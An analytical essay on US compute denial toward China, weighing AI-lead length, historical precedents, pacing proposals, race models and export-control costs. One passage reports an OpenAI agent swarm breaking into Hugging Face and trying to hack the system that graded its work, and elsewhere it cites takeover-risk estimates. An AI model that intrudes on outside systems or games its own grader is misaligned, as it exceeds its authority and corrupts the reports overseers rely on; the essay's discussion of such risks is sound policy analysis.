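The diffusion argument is weakest where people can adopt AI without reorganising anything. OpenAI's researchers, for example, nearly quadrupled their daily use of AI between mid-August and October. Software and research may change within months while hospitals and factories take decades, so a short lead would matter in a few industries long before it affected national output. Ding's history is also about technologies that needed human operators. AI that can do a whole job on its own might spread faster, because employers could hire it much as they hire people.

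### How many AI workers can a country run?

Compute denial could pay even if the lead in models made no difference, because a country needs chips to use AI as well as to develop it. The number of AI workers it can run at once is roughly:

AI workers = chips × tokens per second from each chip / tokens per second used by each worker

Suppose an H200 produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its tasks, and each AI worker uses 50. One chip could then run 20 workers. By May, BIS had approved roughly 880,000 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, enough to run 17.6 million workers. These rates are illustrative, and a very large model would produce fewer tokens per chip.

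The ratio between the two countries does not depend on those assumptions. If the United States has seven times China's computing power, both countries devote the same share of it to running models, and those models need the same amount of computing power, the United States can run seven AI workers for each Chinese one. Unlike a lead in models, this advantage lasts as long as the compute gap does, even if China's best model becomes just as good.

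Chinese developers seem to feel this shortage. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese AI companies say scarce computing power is one of their main constraints. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Officials who judge denial only by the lag between models will miss this benefit.

A sevenfold advantage in chips is probably worth much less than seven times as much, for three reasons.

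Chinese models may need less computing power for the same job. AISI compared pairs of models on the price of hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If prices were proportional to the computing power used, GLM-5.2's advantage would cut a 7-to-1 gap in workers to less than 3 to 1, and V4 Pro's would reverse it. But prices also include profit margins, which are probably higher in the United States, and American companies sell cheaper models for easy tasks.

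Extra workers also add less and less, because a country will give its first million AI workers the most valuable jobs and the next million less valuable ones. If total value rises with the square root of the number of workers, seven times as many workers produce about 2.6 times the value.

Finally, companies have to find valuable uses for the extra computing power. If American companies are slow to reorganise, much of it will go to tasks of little value. Ding's argument and the argument from compute therefore support each other more than they conflict. A large stock of chips raises the limit on how much AI a country can use, and adoption determines how close it gets to that limit.

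### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. That lead lasted about eight times as long as today's lead in AI and involved a weapon that could destroy a city, yet it gave the United States surprisingly little control over its main rival.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It may also have made Stalin more cautious. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union did not attack the planes supplying the city.

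But the monopoly did not prevent the blockade or the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia earlier that year. It also did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The historian David Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness.

The United States was also slow to turn the atomic bomb into a usable force. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, three months before the American monopoly ended, a group of senior American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet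 Union surrender.

American intelligence had overestimated how much time was left. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that plans to use its lead in the final year may make the same mistake and wait until the lead is gone.

AI differs from the bomb in one way that favours the leader. The United States took three years to build its fiftieth bomb, but anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. The other limits would still apply. Truman rejected calls for a preventive war, and a rival that expects to catch up soon has good reason to refuse demands and wait. If the leader is unwilling to carry out its threats, even a four-year lead may be too short to make the rival comply.

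### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Some military leads have lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that China had not caught up with American weapons, despite heavy spending and successful espionage, because the weapons had become so complex. A military aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. As the number of parts grows, they can interfere with one another in more ways. Engineers learn to solve those problems mostly through experience, which a spy can't steal along with an engine's drawings.

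They compared two attempts to catch up. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later, because its existing shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers could handle most of the work. China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took longer. The Chinese J-20 entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the F-22, and at first it had to use less powerful engines.

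An AI model differs from both a ship and a fighter. Training one is complex, but a follower can distil the finished model or steal its weights, and neither method can copy a jet engine. The head start in hacking lasted four to six months, not 11 years.

The Gillis' argument applies much better to the chips. A lithography machine has a great many precise parts, and China has spent years trying to build one as advanced as ASML's. Compute denial therefore uses a lead in chips, which is hard to copy, to protect a lead in models, which is easy to copy. Complexity also protects weapons with built-in AI, since a rival would have to copy the sensors, communications and training along with the model.

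The uses of AI that can be deployed fastest, such as hacking, are mostly software, which rivals can match quickly. Uses that would give a lasting advantage take years to build, and the original lead in models may be gone by then. A six-month lead helps with these slower projects only if the leader can renew it with each new generation of models.

### The limits of moving first

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more broadly that first-mover advantages are smaller than people expect. The history of the tank fits that view. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, when it had fewer than 50 ready and many broke down. At Cambrai in November 1917, hundreds of them broke through the German lines, but German counterattacks soon recovered much of the ground. In 1940 Germany defeated France and its allies with fewer tanks than they had, because it had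 learned from Britain's early mistakes and found a better way to use tanks.

Moving first can even cancel the leader's older advantage. HMS Dreadnought made Britain's large fleet of earlier battleships obsolete along with everyone else's, so Germany had a smaller gap to close. Something similar could happen in AI if a new method made the leader's large stock of chips less useful.

There are exceptions. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used stealth aircraft and precision bombs in large numbers, and Iraq had no time to adapt. But Iraq was a much weaker country and had no nuclear weapons.

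China's nuclear weapons limit what any AI lead could achieve against it. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Fearon doubts that even AGI would let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. Even a leader with far more wealth and much stronger conventional forces could not safely invade.

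A rival's leaders may believe a lead of months is decisive even if it isn't. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders thought an American developer was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack its data centres first, even if the developer could do no such thing.

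## Can a lead be spent on making AI safer?

A lead may also be valuable because its holder can spend some of it on safety. A developer with a rival close behind has good reason to use each new model as soon as it works, while one that is two years ahead can stop to check whether the model deceives people or attacks computers without being asked to, and still stay ahead. By this argument, compute denial is a safety policy as well as a way to compete with China.

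### Two years ahead, with six months to spare

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead could be used to make AI safer, writing that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thought the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. It might also have to move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thought a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but he expected a country only two months ahead to race on because it would have no margin.

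Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave similar numbers in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own AI was safe. If the United States and China were level, neither could slow down without risking domination by the other. Speeding up to stay ahead would use the time a country wanted for caution. Amodei saw export controls, which hold the rival back instead, as a partial way around that trade-off, though he admitted the plan might be futile. He accepted that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this hardly mattered because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest.

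The United States leads by about six months, not two years. If it spent the same proportion of that lead, it would get six weeks of extra safety work.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to start slowing down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

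His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Companies would go on training models, but they would take longer to align and safeguard them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
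3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. Each month that chip controls add to the lead is therefore a month that American companies could spend on safety. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had already called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

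In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again paired talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten those controls, including the MATCH Act. The sequel also outlines a law for American companies, which would slow development mainly by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones.

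In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. Both figures are medians from wide ranges. Today's lead would probably be long enough to absorb such a delay, even if China kept its full pace. Anthropic's own first steps are much smaller. By Lifland's estimate, its trial of a 14-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it lasted throughout the takeoff, and a six-week delay to one large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

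### A year at half speed

Amodei's limit is exact only if the follower keeps its pace while the leader slows. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress while the follower makes 12, so the lead shrinks to two months. The leader gets six extra months to work on safety before it reaches its next level of capability. If the leader stayed at half speed, the follower would catch up 16 months after the slowdown began.

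Now suppose that half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, through distillation and borrowed methods. When the leader slows to half speed, that part of the follower's progress slows by half as well:

follower's speed = h + (1 − h) × leader's speed

Here h is the homegrown share of the follower's progress, and both speeds are relative to normal. If h is one half, the follower moves at three-quarters speed and makes nine months of progress in the year. The leader has the same six months for safety work but loses only three months of its lead, so it is still five months ahead.

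In general, each month of delay uses up h months of lead, so the longest delay a leader can afford is its lead divided by the homegrown share:

| Homegrown share | Lead left after the year | Longest delay from an 8-month lead | Longest delay from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 3.5 months | 10.7 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 16 months | 12 months |
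| 25% | 6.5 months | 32 months | 24 months |

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. With a six-month lead, the United States could gain that much time only if at least half of China's progress depended on American work, and it would have no lead left at the end.

The follower would not slow down at once, because it would still have existing American models and methods to copy. If that backlog lasted six months, the follower would make 10.5 months' worth of progress in the year, and the leader would finish 3.5 months ahead instead of five.

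### What would slow down with America

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think policymakers should ask how large the lag would be if American companies slowed down, because two followers with the same lag today could have very different lags after a year of pacing. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a US-derived part. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, help from American models, and practice tasks that Chinese developers buy for reinforcement learning.

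Nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from their own research, but Parrack's figures allow a rough guess. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer's advantage in computing power makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's at equal capability. If Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed a fairly constant time behind, their own research may supply only a little over half of their progress. A six-month lead would then allow nearly a year of delay. This guess could easily be wrong, because Chinese companies also learn a great deal from one another, and that progress would continue without American help.

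A slowdown by American companies would not affect all of the US-derived part equally. Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out, but smuggled chips would work as fast as before. Pacing therefore does little to limit the computing power China gets from abroad, while chip controls do little to prevent copying. This is a better reason to combine the two policies than wanting a longer lead.

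Tilmanr and Schaeffer give priority to distillation because it may matter a lot and looks relatively easy to fix. In the example where half of the follower's progress comes from its own research, suppose the American companies blocked all copying for the year as well as slowing down. The follower would have only its own research to rely on, so it would also move at half speed, and the lead would still be eight months at the end of the year. In practice, some copying would continue, and the follower would put more effort into its own research.

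### When does a bigger lead produce more caution?

A larger lead makes caution possible, but developers still have to choose it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

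A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To win itself, it has to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore safely choose

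s = Δ/e

or full safety, if Δ/e is more than 1. In this model a bigger lead does produce more caution, in direct proportion. The table shows the chance of disaster if full safety takes 24 months of extra work, the top of Amodei's range:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Amodei's rule matches the first column, where the leader can slow down by exactly the length of its lead. With less enmity, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the follower would rather see the leader finish safely than win the race itself with dangerous AI.

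This limit depends on how much China, the follower, fears an American victory, and American fear of a Chinese victory doesn't affect it. Halving China's fear has the same effect as doubling the lead. If denial doubled both the lead and China's fear, the leader could be no more cautious than before. Bauschard raises a related danger, that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". In the model, the follower can only respond by speeding up, but a real government could also attack.

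In later models, the link between leads and caution is less reliable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager let developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and studied what happened when computing power became cheaper for one of them. A large enough subsidy to one developer could bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. When developers differed in productivity, subsidising the more productive one was often better for safety than subsidising its rivals. But a subsidy to a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made disaster more likely. Denial raises a rival's costs instead of lowering the leader's, so these results don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that using denial to help a slightly more careful developer could also make the race more dangerous.

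The time left in the race matters too. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that when developers could reach supremacy soon, those who ignored safety were bound to win. A six-month lead is little protection if the follower could finish in seven months by skipping every safety check.

All these models assume that developers understand the risk and want to avoid it. A company that thinks its AI is already safe has no reason to spend any of its lead, however long it is.

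### Rivals closer than China

How long a developer can delay for safety without losing its lead depends on its nearest rival, and Anthropic's nearest rival is another American company. Suppose OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic and Moonshot is six. Anthropic could delay on its own for two months before OpenAI caught up. Tighter chip controls might put Moonshot nine months behind, but Anthropic would still have only two months.

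In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying in front so that others copy its safety practices, because the strategy encourages them to race towards superintelligence too.

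Amodei's answer in the ChinaTalk interview was that one law can bind every American company at once. The margin over China would then be available to all of them together. The AI Futures Project suggests several forms such a law could take:

- Companies stop improving frontier models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research.
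- Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government sets a maximum.

These rules differ in how much lead they would protect. Reserving 70% of computing power for customers keeps revenue coming in, but it could give distillers more access to American models. The nine-month rule would slow progress most when AI was accelerating its own development fastest. The project preferred the limit on risk in principle, but thought it would take longer to prepare and be easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse.

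As an illustration, the group supposed that racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a well-run limit on risk might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These are guesses by people who consider AI extremely dangerous, and even by their numbers, using the lead well would remove less than half of the risk.

### A lead that nobody spends

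American politicians already treat the race with China as a reason not to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If any loss of lead is unacceptable, a 24-month lead is no easier to use for safety work than a six-month one. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead has the same problem, because each month spent on safety shortens the lead by a month.

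Companies have given up some time for safety, but mostly after something went wrong. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A steadier pace might have avoided some of those setbacks, in which case the time saved would offset part of the slowdown.

There is also a reasonable argument for continuing to save the lead. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time will be most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety work. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* notes that the case for pacing depends partly on companies being close to fully automating AI research. Anyone who thinks companies are years away from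 that would save the lead for later.

But a lead saved for later can disappear. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) warns that China could steal a superhuman AI researcher just when the United States most needs time, leaving American developers no lead to give up for safety. Parrack argues that pacing would also give them time to improve their security, which is a reason to spend some of the lead early to protect the rest.

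A law could make it harder to postpone caution indefinitely. A mandatory waiting period, for example, would apply to each new model automatically, so nobody would have to decide in the middle of a race that it is time to slow down.

### Buying the time by agreement

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people in AI, that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. A lead is one answer, because it could let America slow down alone, but an agreement between the two countries would make that unnecessary. If both countries went at half speed for a year, they would gain six months for safety work and the lead would stay the same.

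Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. The formula above supports his view. A six-month lead could allow five years of delay only if no more than a tenth of China's progress were homegrown. Doubling the compute gap would add about 3.3 months to the lead, which would allow another three to seven months of delay if the homegrown share were between half and all.

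Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break out and race to superintelligence. Amodei said in early 2025 that a treaty might make things 10% safer, and that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to stop. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses little hope for domestic regulation and even less for international restraint.

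The signals from China are mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. The journal did not call for slowing down. The Chinese company Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". On 20 November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither government gave much detail. Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw the American debate about slowing down as another attempt to contain China.

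A lead would make it safer for the United States to sign an agreement to slow down. Suppose both countries promised to go at half speed and China secretly went at full speed. China would close the gap by half a month each month, so the United States would have 16 months to discover the cheating if it started with an eight-month lead, but only four if it started with a two-month lead. The lead also makes the agreement less attractive to China, which would be promising to stay behind. Chip controls may make that promise harder to obtain.

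Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. How slowly they could go would depend on the size of the lead and how much of China's progress was homegrown.

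## What does denial cost, and how does the rival respond?

The sales American chip companies lose to compute denial are fairly easy to estimate, and for Nvidia they are small. Retaliation, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a more dangerous rivalry could harm the United States far more, but nobody has reliable figures for those harms.

### Lost sales

In May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and said American companies were effectively shut out of it, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If Nvidia sold that much there each year at its present gross margin of 75%, it would earn about $37 billion before operating expenses. That would roughly cover all of Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, which were $9.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $37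 billion a year.

Nvidia isn't short of money for research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, three times its operating expenses. It also has other customers. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House and still defends them, says that every American AI company is short of computing power. He also says that AI chips use so much memory that phones and televisions have become more expensive. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing a Chinese customer costs it only the difference between what that customer and the next one would pay.

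Sudden rule changes cost more, because they leave Nvidia with chips it made for China. It wrote off $4.5 billion in 2025 after the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Beijing can also leave Nvidia with unsold chips, but those lost sales are a cost of Chinese policy rather than American denial. EconoTimes reports a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of Nvidia's 2027 financial year, when Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the chips it had licences for. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

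Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose. China provided more than a third of sales at both ASML and its American counterpart Applied Materials in 2024, and these companies depend on sales to pay for the next generation of machines. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries.

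### Enforcement and third countries

The government spends little on enforcement. BIS's entire budget was about $190 million in 2025, and the administration asked for about $300 million for 2026. SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade with China in 2026. Companies pay for much of the checking. Nvidia said in November that it would use monitoring software on more than 100,000 of its chips at foreign cloud companies, according to EconoTimes. That is far fewer than the 750,000 to 1 million restricted chips that may already have reached China.

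More money would not solve every problem. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, after the reports became a public scandal.

Denial also affects countries that are not its target. The November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts American companies, so a Malaysian data-centre operator now faces delays that an American competitor in the same city avoids. Chinese companies may benefit from the resentment this causes. Winter-Levy (2024) reports in *The AI Export Dilemma* that Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying advanced American chips, put $400 million into Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). He also reports that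 supporters of wider exports worry that India and the United Arab Emirates would stop cooperating on AI safety if the United States limited their access to chips and models.

### Rare earths and other retaliation

China can retaliate because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and hard drives. Its clearest retaliation for chip controls involved other metals. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

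Rare earths gave China more leverage, which it used to get an American export restriction suspended. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, in response to American tariffs, and Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of rare-earth magnets. That October, China announced much wider limits, shortly after the United States had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Within weeks, Trump and Xi met and both governments suspended their new measures.

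Tariffs, not denial, caused part of this damage. China is still threatening to retaliate, though. On 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule appeared, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". New mines and magnet factories outside China would weaken China's leverage, but they take years to build.

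Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, doubts that selling chips to China would prevent retaliation for long. He expects Beijing to trade minerals for technology only until it can make the technology itself.

### Does denial speed up China's chip industry?

Huang's main argument is that denial protects Huawei from competition. If American companies can't sell in China, Huawei can use the revenue from that market to improve its chips, attract programmers to its software and then export both. In prepared remarks for Congress in December 2026, he said, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology that Huawei came to dominate. *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today* (Alois, 2026) reports his view that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

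Chhabra draws the opposite lesson from 5G. He says China filled the gaps in its supply chain with foreign technology until its companies could, with the help of subsidies, push out their competitors. On this account, selling China AI chips would repeat the mistake.

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted AI chips, but it spent more as American restrictions tightened. Its first national chip fund, set up in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. A second fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and a third raised 344 billion in 2024, roughly as much as the first two together.

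The controls probably changed Chinese demand more than they changed Chinese policy. Before 2022, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips with worse software. By July 2026, Chinese chips held more than half of China's AI chip market, according to Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon will probably dominate sales for AI servers (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Eric Xu of Huawei says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*).

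Market share can rise without an increase in production. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell 1 million chips in China in a year, each side has half the market. If foreign sales then fall to 250,000, the Chinese share rises to 80%, but China gets 750,000 fewer new chips. Production is a better measure of self-reliance, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

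Factories seem to limit that production more than demand does. In 2026 Huawei took 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon took 11%, and 15 Chinese AI chip companies were competing for the same production lines, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Extra demand can't raise output much while the lines are full, although the higher profits will help pay for new ones. Whether Huang is right therefore depends largely on the controls on chipmaking equipment. Without them, a protected market would let Huawei expand quickly.

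Chinese executives say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. McGuire cites similar complaints from Alibaba and others as proof that the controls work, and expects the controls to hurt more as frontier models need more chips. But American developers also say they need more computing power. The complaints show that Chinese companies would use more chips if they had them, but they don't show how much of the shortage the controls caused.

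Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent. When the United States offered China good chips in 2026, Beijing held most of them back, and several large internet companies got only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters. But this refusal came after years of American restrictions, so it doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never cut off supplies.

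### When denial would shorten the lead

Denial narrows the compute gap only if it leads China to make more chips than it loses in imports. Suppose denial stops imports of 880,000 H200-class chips every year, about as much computing power as Huawei should produce in 2026, and that the protected market makes Chinese output grow by 50% a year instead of 30%. These growth rates are invented. The running totals would be:

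| Year | Imports lost so far | Extra Chinese chips so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 0.2 million |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 0.7 million |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 3.5 million | 3.6 million |
| 5 | 4.4 million | 7.1 million |

Under denial, China would have fewer chips for three years than without denial, and more from the fourth. If the lost imports would also have grown by 50% a year, it would have fewer until the tenth year. And if full production lines kept output from growing faster than 30%, denial would never leave China with more chips.

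This explains why people who expect dangerous AI soon worry less about the rival becoming self-reliant. Amodei, who expects the critical period by 2030, could accept a stronger Huawei in the decade after it. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades has more reason to worry about the later years in the table.

A middle course is to rent China computing power instead of selling it chips. McGuire points out that a government can cut off a cloud customer at once, whereas a ban on chip sales takes years to have its full effect because the buyer keeps its old chips. But the cloud company has to know who its customers are, and Chinese developers can use front companies to hide their identity. Rented chips also train models just as well as purchased ones until someone cuts off access.

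### What happened with CoCom

The United States and its allies ran a much larger denial policy during the Cold War. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep weapons, nuclear equipment and useful civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and any member could block a change to its lists of controlled goods.

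Several studies concluded that these controls had little effect. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson reached that view in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), partly because the Soviet Union bought little from the West anyway and could make or smuggle much of what it needed. Economists later tested whether the Western machines it bought legally were more productive than Soviet ones. Donald Green and Herbert Levine estimated in 1977 that they were far more productive, but Martin Weitzman used a different statistical model in 1979 and found no clear difference. If Weitzman was right, withholding more machines would not have slowed Soviet growth much.

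Computers are a closer parallel to AI chips. The Soviet Union decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 and was producing its first copies by the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling a newer line. In the 1980s Western analysts generally thought Soviet computers were at least five to ten years behind. CoCom restricted computer exports throughout this period, but Soviet industry was also bad at mass-producing reliable parts, so it is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused.

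Evasion was also a problem. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. American officials said restoring the navy's ability to track Soviet submarines would cost billions of dollars. Critics replied that the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

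CoCom's export controls were costly to its members, though their results were uncertain. A 1987 panel of the US National Academies estimated that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Most of the lost exports would have gone to other Western countries, whose companies avoided American suppliers because of the paperwork. Winter-Levy notes that later US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow.

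CoCom is an imperfect guide to compute denial. AI chips have fewer suppliers than most of the goods on its lists, and they go out of date within a few years, so even a short delay matters. Both differences make denial more effective. But China is far better than the Soviet Union was at turning technology into products, and the West depends on Chinese exports as it never did on Soviet ones.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

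A rival that thinks it is about to lose permanently can respond more strongly than by buying chips elsewhere. It can pool its chips in a national project, which by the earlier calculation could shorten the lead by about ten months. It can also steal the leader's best model. A longer lead makes theft more rewarding, because a rival 24 months behind gains four times as much time from a stolen model as one six months behind.

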